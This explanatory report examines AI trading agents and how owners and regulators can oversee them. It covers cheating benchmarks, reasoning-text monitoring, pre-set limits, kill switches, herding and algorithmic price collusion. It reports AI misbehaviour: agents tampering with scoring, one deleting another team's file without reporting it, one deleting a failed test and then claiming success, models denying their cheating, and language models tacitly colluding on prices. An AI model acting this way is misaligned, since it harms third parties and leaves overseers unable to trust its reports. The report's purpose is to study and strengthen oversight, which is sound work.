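The best current comparison covers ordinary computer tasks, not trading. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete a task. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The table combines the tracker's rates with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

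| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report. Whoever assigned the task would have seen that the space was free, but not that the other team had lost a file.

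Cheating rates differ enough between models to matter when an owner chooses one. But the rates do not carry over directly to trading, because most trading turns probably offer less opportunity to cheat than a scenario designed to test for it. If a rate of 0.8% of runs did carry over, an agent that runs every hour would cheat about once every five days. The rates also measure only how often agents cheated, not whether they admitted it.

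Every model in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, models often did not admit it. Asking an agent whether it followed the rules is therefore a poor substitute for checking its actions.

Agents also misreport their work in real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a software test that it had failed to convert, then said the tests were converted. The deletion appeared in its reasoning text, which many models write before they answer, but not in its final summary.

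Teammates can also influence whether an agent cheats. In experiments reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round when they knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model would behave on a team.

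### Why imperfect rationales still help

An incomplete explanation can still help a reviewer find a fault. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that monitoring models' reasoning text will miss some misbehaviour but is promising enough to use alongside other safety methods. With human traders, researchers can see the information and the trade but not the thinking in between. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) points out that an agent's written plans offer a view of this step, provided that researchers first verify that the text matches the agent's actions.

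Terminal Pro's development is good evidence for this view. Barton and colleagues had a model classify 4,900 samples of reasoning text by what seemed to drive each decision. In 32.5% of decisions not to trade, the text put fees first. The developers moved the sentence about fees next to information about typical price moves, and the share fell below 10%. The text also reflected the agents' misreading of the DOGPANTS collapse. After the developers explained the compensation for holders more clearly, agents in the affected tests invested 78.0% of their money, up from 42.9%.

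The second change is more convincing because it affected what agents did with money as well as what they wrote. The fall in sell decisions that cited invented rules is harder to interpret because the new prompt told agents not to invent rules. Some may have stopped citing them but kept selling for the same underlying reason.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly argues that a fluent rationale can suggest a hypothesis or summarise a pattern, but its plausibility is not evidence that it identifies the source of the decision. Reasoning text may also become less helpful to reviewers. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

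### Making a rationale checkable

Ren and colleagues rank evidence about an agent much as an auditor would. Records from a broker, an exchange or a blockchain come first, because the agent does not control them. Internal logs, reruns and inspection of the model come next, and the agent's own reasoning and stated confidence come last. In their fictional example, an agent's own figure for its holding is 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800.

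A rationale becomes much more useful when each statement in it links to one of these records:

| Statement | Record to check | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "Ether rose 5% in the past hour" | The data in the prompt, with the time it arrived | A misread or outdated figure |
| "Your strategy says to buy momentum" | The settings and strategy in force on that turn | An invented rule or a deleted strategy |
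| "The position can fall 19.6% before liquidation" | The leverage and the exchange's margin rules | A wrong calculation |
| "A stop-loss is in place at $2,450" | The broker's list of open orders | A stop-loss that was never placed |
| "The position earned $12 in funding" | The account's payment record | Income that does not exist |

Software could make most of these comparisons, so the owner would need to read only the mismatches. Barton and colleagues propose attaching to every order the information the agent saw and the versions of the prompt and settings it was using. Few systems keep anything close to a full record, and Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

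Even a rationale that passes every check in the table may not explain the trade. Ether may have risen 5%, and the strategy may favour momentum, but the agent may have bought ether because it was first in the list. To test whether the stated reason led to the trade, the reviewer still has to rerun the agent with something changed. The reviewer should do this soon after the trade, because AI companies update the models they host and a later rerun may use a different model.

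## Which controls work when no person approves each trade?

An owner who tests an agent's rationale for a trade usually does so after the money has moved. Per-trade approval lets a person stop a bad order first, but only if that person is available and pays attention. Without that approval, owners have to rely on limits set in advance, automatic checks on each order, and records that let them find mistakes soon afterwards.

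### What approval catches and what it costs

A person who sees an order before it goes out can catch errors visible in the order itself, such as a purchase of $5,000 instead of $500, an unfamiliar coin or too much leverage. For this reason, Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, a guide from a comparison site that earns money from featured partners, recommends keeping order previews on. Approval is less likely to catch mistakes from earlier steps, such as a misread company report, and it can't catch an order the agent failed to send, such as a stop-loss.

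A person can often keep up with approvals for a single agent. DXAP's agents had 14,596 filled orders in 231,638 turns, or about one for every 16 turns. At that rate, an agent that runs every hour would need approval once or twice a day, and one that runs every 15 minutes would need it about six times a day. Keeping up would be much harder with an auto-bidder that revises a battery's bids hundreds of times a day.

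Timing is the harder problem for a small investor. The median DXAP trade in mid-August lasted about two hours, so a trade proposed at midnight would often be out of date by breakfast. In the most volatile coins, the price typically moved 1.75% in an hour. An approval therefore needs a price limit and an expiry time, or the owner may approve a trade quite different from the one the agent proposed. Requiring approval is riskier for closing a position than for opening one, because a loss can grow while the agent waits.

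People may also approve too readily. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and they did worse on a monitoring task than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully accurate instruments.

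People can also trust an algorithm too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had seen an algorithm make errors were less willing to use it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. An owner might therefore approve everything until the first large loss and then reject good trades. Neither experiment involved trading agents, and people may be more careful with their own money. But a trading agent gives a fluent reason for each order, which could make the order easier to approve.

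A warning may not stop a mistaken trade, as a case from banking shows. The FCA fined a Citigroup company £27.7 million for control failures that let a trader mistakenly sell $1.4 billion of shares in European markets. The trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without scrolling through all the alerts in it, and no automatic block rejected the whole order. A person was in charge of the order from the start, but a firm limit on its size would have been a more useful control.

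### The debate among regulators

In 2026, regulators debated how far to rely on a "human in the loop", a person who reviews or approves what an AI system does. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told heads of trading in a February speech, *Renaissance at market speed*, that "at market speed, you can't have a human approving every decision". He wanted firms to set guardrails before they use a model, watch for unexpected behaviour while it runs, and guard against model drift, a gradual change in how well it works.

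Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, similarly said in June that relying on a person in the loop for all agent actions was unlikely to be realistic, and that finance might need more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks (*Agents of change*, 2026). *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that officials from the Bank and an international standard-setting body considered overall accountability more important than checks on individual outputs, and wanted firms to make someone responsible for the whole process in which they use AI.

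At roundtables in late 2025, banks and insurers said that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026). Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. These firms would save money if regulators asked for fewer approvals, but they also know from direct experience how hard such systems are to validate.

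Other bodies place more emphasis on human approval. The US brokerage regulator FINRA lists agents acting without human validation and approval as a risk, along with agents exceeding the authority their users meant to give them. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested in its June 2026 consultation that a firm's board could prohibit some uses of AI, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas.

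The FSB's final guidance in October went further, calling for more human oversight and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also stopped recommending that firms treat AI as a "synthetic employee", as CFi.CN's *FSB警告自主AI风险上升 金融机构须强化人类监督* (2026) reports. The FSB warned that AI reasons differently from people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. This is a serious concern for an agent with an outcome objective, because the agent has to fill in much of the goal itself.

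The two sides are closer than they seem, since Rathi and Breeden reject approval of every action and the FSB asks for approval only when a trigger is met. Choosing the triggers is difficult. If they are too broad, the person will approve dozens of routine orders and may stop reading them, and if they are too narrow, costly mistakes will go through without review. Software outside the model should determine when a trigger has been met, because an agent told to "ask before making a risky trade" has to judge the risk itself and may misjudge the trades that most need review.

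Making a named manager accountable gives someone at the firm a reason to pay for good controls and fix them when they fail, but it does not stop an order as withholding approval would. *Financial Body Warns AI In Trading Needs Human Oversight* (Davidson, 2026) reports that an industry review made a similar case in February, arguing that AI would replace people in trading and that this made human accountability critical. The argument applies less to small investors, who already bear their own losses and usually have no staff to build controls. They depend mostly on the limits a broker or platform provides.

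### Limits set before the trade

Limits that software enforces outside the model are the most dependable because they apply regardless of what the model outputs, but each covers a fairly narrow kind of failure.

| Limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Losses beyond the money deposited there | The loss of everything in the account |
| No permission to withdraw | Gifts and payments to strangers | Bad trades |
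| List of permitted assets | Purchases of obscure or banned assets | Bad trades in permitted assets |
| Maximum order size | One huge order | Many smaller orders that add up |
| Cap on total positions | A build-up of exposure | Heavy trading in and out |
| Cap on trades per day | Runaway fees | A few large mistakes |
| Price limit | Purchases far above the expected price | A fair price for a poor investment |

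The limits work best together. Suppose an agent may place orders of up to $5,000, and opening and closing a position costs $5.50. Opening and closing twenty positions in a day would cost $110, or 1.1% of a $10,000 account, even if every order stayed within the size limit. A cap on trades per day would prevent this. Restricting the agent to a list of widely traded assets also gives some protection against false news, because a large company's share price is harder to move than the price of a tiny coin.

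Brokerage customers can use most of these controls in some form. Finder describes caps on order size and value, restrictions to specific symbols on some platforms, and a read-only mode at the broker Webull that lets an agent research and watch the market but not trade. A week or two in read-only mode may reveal that the agent misreads its instructions or would trade far too often, though it won't show whether the agent can make money.

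Banks can also restrict agents before deployment. The FSB describes banks that record the tools each agent can access and the guardrails around it. Some more advanced banks "certify" agents, reviewing and approving them for use within defined boundaries. This gives a bank a clear list of what each agent may do, but if someone changes the model, prompt or tools, the review is outdated until the bank repeats it.

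Owners can easily mistake a preference for a limit. Trading-frequency sliders restrained agents in DX Terminal Pro, but written instructions often overrode them in DXAP, and an owner could not have known which to expect from the labels alone. Barton and colleagues argue that developers should decide deliberately whether written instructions can override a slider, because users treat sliders as commitments. An owner can test a supposed limit by telling an agent in a paper account to exceed it and checking whether the software blocks the order.

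Clear instructions may help too. Barton and colleagues found that Terminal Pro owners who gave their agents specific numbers to follow made money 4.2 times as often as the median. The 87 owners who used the settings but never the chat did best of all the groups, with 41% in profit compared with 16.2% of all accounts. It is unclear what baseline the 4.2 figure uses. It can't be the 16.2%, because then 68% of the owners who gave specific numbers would be in profit, well above the best group's 41%.

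These correlations have other plausible explanations. People who write "sell after a 10% loss" may have more trading experience than people who write "make me rich". Agents whose owners used only the settings may also have traded less and so paid the 2.3% fee less often. The developers could test this by asking a random half of new owners to fill in numbers for position size, losses and exits.

### Brackets

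A bracket, which combines a stop-loss with a profit target, keeps working while the agent is idle and the owner is asleep. Barton and colleagues estimated its value by replaying 6,400 closed DXAP positions with a stop-loss at 2% and a target at 4%. In the replay, the bracket improved the result by an average of 39 basis points per position (uncertainty range 21.3 to 56.5).

Most of the gain came from preventing very large losses. On the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation, the bracket improved the result by an average of 717 bp. Spread over all 6,400 positions, that is 23 bp, or about 60% of the total gain. Without the liquidated positions, the improvement was 16.6 bp, with a range from 2.1 to 30.8 bp.

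Of the 16 exit rules tested, eleven clearly improved results, but none made the agents profitable, and even the best left an average loss of 9.5 basis points per position. An exit rule can limit the damage from a bad purchase, but it can't give a purchase an advantage it never had. Setting the stop-loss further away in the most volatile markets made results worse.

The replay probably overstates the benefit because DXAP's simulator did not include slippage. Slippage is worst in sudden drops, when an owner most needs a stop-loss.

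The benefit also depends on the software placing the bracket. Over 48 hours, a fault left 24 of 35 new positions unprotected. If it struck at random, a benefit of 39 bp per protected position would have averaged only about 12 bp across all 35. Two days can't show how often this happened over the summer, but the safeguard is clearly weak if the trade can go ahead when it fails.

Barton and colleagues call fixing this the highest-value change in their record. They propose sending the purchase and its protective bracket as a single order, so the exchange accepts both or neither. If an exchange doesn't support this, the software could check for the bracket right after the purchase, try again if it is missing, and close the position if the second attempt fails, though the position would still be unprotected for a short time.

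### Leverage that depends on volatility

DXAP's agents used the same median leverage in calm and volatile markets, and requiring them to state the distance to liquidation did not change their position sizes. Barton and colleagues conclude that the trading tool should set leverage according to recent volatility. They did not test a particular formula, but one simple rule is to keep liquidation at least k typical daily moves away. If σ is the typical hourly move and m is the share of the position that the exchange requires as a remaining stake, the highest permitted leverage is

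L = 1 / (k × σ × √24 + m)

With k = 5 and the simulator's m of 0.4%, the leverage cap would be 12.5 for the least volatile group of DXAP coins, where the typical hourly move was 0.31%. For the most volatile group, where it was 1.75%, the cap would be 2.3, less than half the leverage the agents typically chose. The caps would have to be lower on a real exchange with stricter margin rules.

Lower leverage alone would make liquidation less likely but would not reduce the loss from a given fall in price, so the tool should also take smaller positions in volatile coins. Both rules depend on past volatility, so they would give little warning of sudden news. For example, a coin that has hardly moved for a day could get the highest permitted leverage an hour before it collapses.

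### Automatic checks on the order

Some checks have a clear right answer. Before sending a sell order, software can look up whether the account holds the asset. Finder describes a December 2025 study in which an agent sold a position but made later decisions as if it still held it. Checking the broker's record would block a second sale of that position, but the agent might still decline to buy something else on the mistaken assumption that it was fully invested. Similar checks can reject duplicate orders, outdated prices and positions above the limit.

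Other checks estimate risk. Barton and colleagues tested whether software could pick out the DXAP orders most likely to end in liquidation. The simpler version used 25 measurable features of the situation. The other added the internal signals of a small language model that read the same text as the trading agent and then the agent's order. Each version flagged the 10% of orders with the highest estimated risk.

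| Method | Liquidations caught, out of 205 | Share of flagged orders that ended in liquidation |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | About 20 | 3.2% |
| 25 measurable features | 57 | 8.9% |
| Features plus the small model's signals | 71 | 11.1% |

The simpler check accounted for most of the liquidations caught. The small model caught 14 more, but the researchers call its advantage provisional because the lower end of the uncertainty range was barely above zero. The improvement appeared only after the small model had read the order, which suggests that it is suited to screening finished orders rather than warning an agent beforehand about a dangerous market.

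Even the better check missed 134 of the 205 liquidations, so it can't replace brackets or leverage caps. It could, however, select orders for a person to review. The reviewer would look at about 640 orders instead of 6,400, and about one in nine would end in liquidation, compared with one in 31 of all orders. That is close to the risk-based approval the FSB wants. It would also make the reviewer's job less monotonous, although most flagged orders would still be false alarms.

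### Alerts and reconciliation

An alert is useful only if someone reads it and can act on it. Knight Capital's staff did not act on 97 warning emails, and an owner who gets notifications for every trade may start to ignore them. A better alert reports something unusual, such as a large daily loss, a missing bracket or an order that the limits blocked.

The right alert threshold depends on how much the account normally moves. Suppose its value typically swings by 1% a day and its results follow a normal distribution. An alert at a 2% daily loss would go off about eight times a year through ordinary bad luck, and one at 3% about once every two years. Real accounts have more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts, so both would probably go off somewhat more often. If losses can grow overnight, the software should also block new positions without waiting for the owner to wake up.

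Reconciliation means comparing the agent's records of holdings, cash and open orders with the broker's. Software can do this at the start of every turn and correct the agent's records wherever they differ. This would reveal a sale the agent has forgotten, a duplicate purchase, a stop-loss it never placed or recorded income that does not exist. It would not catch a foolish purchase that both the agent and the broker recorded correctly.

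### Logs and rollback

A decision log like Terminal Pro's lets someone find the cause of a bad trade and keep it from happening again, though it does not stop the trade itself. FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests logging prompts and outputs and tracking which model version was in use and when, according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

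The FSB also lists version control, which lets a firm return to an earlier prompt or configuration. If an agent starts trading three times as often after a change to its prompt, the owner can restore the old wording within minutes, but this does not undo the trades already made. A firm may be unable to roll back if an outside company runs the model and has withdrawn the old version. The FSB therefore recommends that firms get contractual rights to timely information from their suppliers and use other controls where they cannot roll back.

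### The kill switch

A kill switch should act directly on the broker or the order path so that it works even when the agent has failed. A message asking the agent to stop is a poor substitute, because the model may be between turns or may misunderstand. Pausing an agent can also leave its old orders open.

Cancelling every open order can create a new danger, because some of those orders may be stop-losses. If an owner presses the switch while the agent holds a leveraged ether position, and the software cancels the position's stop-loss and take-profit orders along with the rest, nothing will close the position before liquidation. Selling everything at once avoids this but may mean accepting very poor prices in a falling market. A sensible default is to cancel orders that would open or enlarge a position, keep those that would close it, and let the owner decide what to sell.

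The owner also has to press the switch in time. One who checks the account once a day could leave a faulty agent that runs hourly going for another 23 turns. An automatic switch triggered by losses is faster, but it can also stop an agent that is working properly and has only been unlucky. Breeden has raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market, where a false alarm would affect far more people.

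### The $10,000 account with these controls

In the earlier example, the owner could put the $10,000 in a separate account with no withdrawals and permit only bitcoin and ether. Software would cap total positions at $5,000 and leverage at 5, reject any purchase without a bracket, and require the owner's approval for any exception. It would also block new positions for the day once losses, including those on open positions, reached $300, and stop the agent entirely if the account fell to $9,000.

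If every stop-loss filled at its price, three losing trades in a row would cost $316.50 and end the day's trading, though a sudden drop could cost more. An agent with no skill at forecasting would lose an average of $5.50 per trade, and none of the listed controls would prevent that.

The $9,000 floor would eventually stop such an agent, but it would also stop many that are merely unlucky. An agent that breaks even on average after fees would still have roughly a 30% chance of hitting the floor within 50 trades. A floor of $8,000 would reduce that to about 4%, but the owner would risk twice as much money.

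## What happens when many agents trade alike?

A stop-loss 2% below the purchase price is a sensible control for the $10,000 account. But if thousands of agents buy the same coin in the same hour and all set that stop-loss, a 2% fall triggers thousands of sales, which push the price down further. No owner could predict this from their own account, where every limit is working as intended.

Agents that trade alike create two risks, herding and tacit collusion. In herding, agents buy or sell the same thing together and can push its price far from what it is worth. In tacit collusion, rival sellers keep prices high without agreeing to. Trading agents have herded with real money, but most of the evidence that software can collude comes from simulations.

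### How a crowd forms without communication

On March 1, 2026, the third day of DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a coin called FEET within one hour. Barton and colleagues report that the agents made 441 purchases in a minute at the peak. The agents could not message each other, but they all read the same prices and trading volumes, and each purchase raised the figures that later agents saw. One agent might buy after a small rise, and another might buy five minutes later because the first purchases had made the rise bigger.

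Sales spread the same way. The researchers counted 3,878 sell cascades, in which at least ten agents sold the same coin within ten minutes. In the largest, agents sold POOPCOIN 438 times, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales.

The number of cascades probably overstates the herding. The agents took about 300,000 actions across 12 coins in 21 days, or roughly eight per coin every ten minutes. If half were sales, an average coin would have had four sales in ten minutes, and a popular one could often have reached ten without any chain reaction. The FEET episode is stronger evidence of herding because it involved 45% of all active agents.

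The agents' portfolios also grew more alike. The researchers measured the overlap between two portfolios as the number of coins in both divided by the number in either. The average rose from 0.304 to 0.473 during the event. But the game was eliminating coins, which raises the overlap even without herding. Two agents that each pick four coins at random have an average overlap of about 0.22 when choosing from 12 coins and 0.36 when choosing from eight.

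The agents also did not all trade in the same direction. They made 92.9% of their trades in five-minute periods when others were both buying and selling the same coin. This is weak evidence of balance, since a period with 100 purchases and one sale would count. Still, it shows that agents running the same model can disagree if their owners give them different settings and strategies.

Barton and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the cascades. The shared model, prompt structure and market data probably all contributed, but people also rush into rising memecoins. A platform could separate these causes by giving randomly chosen agents a different model or a different view of the market.

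### Do language models herd more than people?

Language models herded less than financial professionals in a laboratory experiment, where herding meant following the crowd regardless of one's own information. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) repeated a 2009 study of 32 professionals with four language models in their place. Each trader received a private signal about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100, and the signal was right 70% of the time. Traders also saw the earlier trades, then chose to buy, sell or do nothing.

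In one version, traders could profit from herding because the price adjusted too slowly to what earlier trades revealed. The table shows the results.

| | Professionals | Models with the original instructions | Models guided to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always followed their own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Herded | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |

The models' independence came from a mistake. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30 on average, so it should sell. But the earlier purchases suggested that other traders had received good signals. With those signals taken into account, the asset was worth about 83, so buying was the better choice.

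When the models were given guidance on making the most profitable decision, their average payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95, although they also had more opportunities to profit from herding. Owners and banks will want their agents to make the most profitable decisions, so the low rate of herding seen under the original instructions may not last. The models tested were also several generations old.

In the experiment, each trader received a separate signal, but trading agents often read the same prices and news. An agent that ignores the crowd and relies on its own information will still trade like the others if they have the same information. The experiment therefore does not contradict what happened with FEET.

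Evidence from other studies is also mixed. Ren and colleagues describe a simulation with up to 1,000 agents in which optimistic beliefs spread and produced bubbles, and a test in which models copied analysts' ratings from their prompts. They found no study that applied standard measures of herding to live trading by agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has tested whether agents move together more when markets are under stress.

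### When agreement helps and when it hurts

Agents that act alike can make prices more accurate if they are right. If they are wrong, adding more of them does little to cancel out their errors. Suppose each agent's errors have variance σ² and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error of N agents is then

(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Only the first part shrinks as N grows. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) estimated these quantities by giving seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and subtracting the portion of each response explained by the gap between price and value. A single model had a variance of 0.021, and adding more models could not bring it below 0.010. At those values, 100 agents would reduce the error only about as much as two independent ones.

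More capable models acted more alike, but having the same developer made no significant difference. Owners may therefore get less variety than they expect by using models from different companies. These results come from only seven models, and the 21 pairs they form are not independent observations.

The researchers then put agents in a simulated market with one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The other traders bought and sold at random. When the agents saw an accurate estimate of the value, the price followed the true value more closely as their share of the market grew. When every agent also read eight comments saying that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high, the price errors grew with the agents' share. With only agents in the market, the errors reached five to seven times the baseline level.

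This is good evidence that the same similarity can steady or destabilise a market, but both test conditions were extreme. Real traders never see an accurate estimate of an asset's value, and real news is rarely unanimous. The simulation also had no informed traders who could profit by buying what the misled agents sold. In a real market, such traders could limit the error if they had enough money and were willing to buy during a sharp fall.

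Similarity can also reduce the benefit of having a better model. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, studied a game in which players repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Suppose weaker players lean towards one side with probability ½ + ε, and stronger players spot this and choose the other with probability q. If the stronger players all reason alike, they stop winning once their share of the population passes

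2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, that share is 25%. In a pilot with 11 players, a single agent running the stronger model had a small and noisy advantage, but when six agents ran it, they did worse than the five running the weaker model. Giving each agent a private random number to help it act differently did not restore the advantage, because few choices followed the number. The pilot is small, but it suggests that an owner's gain from upgrading to a better model may disappear once others upgrade too.

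### The Bank of England's simulations

The Bank of England is studying when trading agents might herd, because agents that sell together in a crisis could make it worse. In an April 1 letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) said that the Bank was working on simulation methods with international counterparts. The work could also explore whether agents' goals should take account of public policy objectives. Including those objectives would be a large change from instructions that mention only the owner's return.

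The partners include the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*. They are also considering market-wide kill switches. In a June speech, Breeden warned of a "market meltdown" if agents all reacted alike to the same signal, The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) reports.

The Bank has not said that this is happening. According to the April letter, financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system, but the risk could grow quickly. In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's assessment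 that month examined agents at different institutions responding to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

Simulations suit this question because regulators cannot cause a real panic to study how agents behave, but the results will depend on which other traders the simulation includes. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three types of learning agent on cryptocurrency data. Herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, while agents that tried to manipulate the market had the fewest and longest. A limit designed for one type of agent may therefore have little effect on another.

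### How prices can rise without an agreement

Herding is uncoordinated imitation, as Hansen and Lee explain, while collusion involves coordination that raises the participants' profits. Companies usually collude by agreeing on prices, but they can also collude tacitly if each learns that the others will retaliate when it cuts its price.

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them $10 a unit. One hundred customers each buy one unit from the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices are equal. The table shows what a seller earns in one round.

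| | Rival charges $16 | Rival charges $14 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge $16 | $300 | $0 |
| Charge $14 | $400 | $200 |

In a single round, $14 is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both sellers charge $14 and earn $200. But if they compete every day, each can respond to the other's last price. A seller that cuts its price from $16 gains $100 that day. If the rival then charges $14 for two days, the first seller can earn only $200 a day instead of $300. The price cut loses $100 overall, so both sellers do better by staying at $16, and every customer pays $2 more.

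This works best when sellers notice price cuts quickly. If the rival took ten days to notice, the seller would gain $1,000, and only a price war of more than ten days would make the cut unprofitable. It also works best with few sellers. With ten sellers, one that cut its price would gain $340 on the first day and lose only $20 a day in the price war, so the war would have to last more than 17 days.

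A learning algorithm can arrive at this behaviour without anyone programming it. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of how much each price will earn after each combination of last-round prices. After every round it updates the estimate for the price it chose:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how fast the algorithm learns and δ how much it values future profit. The algorithm usually picks the price with the best estimate and occasionally tries another. If price cuts keep leading to low-profit rounds, the estimate for cutting the price falls.

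*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) gave the first clear demonstration that pricing algorithms can learn to collude. Its simulated sellers used Q-learning and learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This response is stronger evidence of collusion than the high prices, because a failure to find the best price could explain the high prices but not the response.

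Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) extended the idea to financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their simulated traders had private information about an asset and learned to trade on it less aggressively, which kept their profits high and made prices less accurate. In some conditions, the traders sustained this by threatening to trade aggressively as punishment. In others, they held back without any threat because they had all learned in the same biased way, and regulators who look only for punishment would miss this.

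Language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had models set prices for competing sellers, and the prices soon rose above the competitive level. Small changes to the instructions affected how far prices rose, and the models' reasoning suggested that concern about price wars played a part. A company could therefore make collusion more likely with a prompt that never mentions cooperating with competitors. Prices may have risen for a similar reason in the simulated energy market where every household used the same model, but that study did not test for punishment.

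### Whether the effect survives outside the laboratory

Critics doubt that the Q-learning results are a good guide to real markets. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined how the algorithm works in *Artificial Collusion* and saw no immediate reason for alarm. One problem is that the sellers in the 2020 study needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Even a market with 288 rounds a day would take almost four years to reach 400,000 rounds. A company could train its software in a simulation first, but the simulated rivals might behave differently from real ones.

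In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated batteries in an electricity market whose owners used simple learning algorithms, and found outcomes that looked collusive. But they showed that the cause could be algorithms settling on a profitable pattern before trying enough alternatives. Customers would pay the high price whether the cause was collusion or too little experimentation, but a regulator could address the latter by intervening in how the algorithms learn.

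The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. A 2020 study, summarised in AEMC's *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, found that pricing software raised average profit margins by 9%, and by 29% where only two stations shared a postcode area. The theory predicts a larger effect with fewer competitors. But stations did not announce when they adopted the software, so the researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how prices moved.

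People can also do this without software. The same paper cites research on Perth, where petrol retailers learned to follow BP's price increases and raised their margins by up to 57% between 2010 and 2015. Public data on every station's prices made this easier.

Strange prices can arise without collusion. In 2011, one Amazon seller priced a textbook about flies at 1.27 times its competitor's price, while the competitor charged 0.9983 times the first seller's price. Each cycle raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost $23 million. This is better described as two badly matched rules than as a simple case of algorithmic collusion, as the paper presents it, because anyone was unlikely to buy the book.

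### Australia's electricity market

McArdle (2025) reports in *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper ‘Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion’* that AEMC staff wrote the paper in July 2024, but the commission did not publish it until September 2025. The staff argue that the National Electricity Market is unusually vulnerable to such collusion. Every seller offers the same product, the ten largest companies generated nearly 80% of the electricity in 2023, and customers hardly reduce their use when wholesale prices rise. In 2021, the market moved from 48 settlement periods a day to 288, which gave sellers more chances to learn from each other. Sellers can also buy services that use public data on network limits to work out how much their competitors are due to generate for the rest of the day.

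The staff worried most about a group of sellers each moving a small quantity from low price bands to higher ones during the day. In the earlier auction example, demand was 1,000 MW and the price was $120. If the wind, solar and coal plants each move 7% of their capacity to a $250 band, only 997 MW remains on offer at $120 or less, and the price rises to $250. If coal power costs $50 per MWh to produce, the coal plants' hourly profit rises from $28,000 to $74,400.

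If the attempt fails because the wind and solar farms do not join in, the price stays at $120 and the coal plants lose only $1,960 an hour, or 7% of their profit. Software could keep trying such small changes until others followed. However, a company that owned all the coal plants could move 61 MW on its own and get the same price that collusion would bring. A regulator may not be able to distinguish the two cases from the bids alone.

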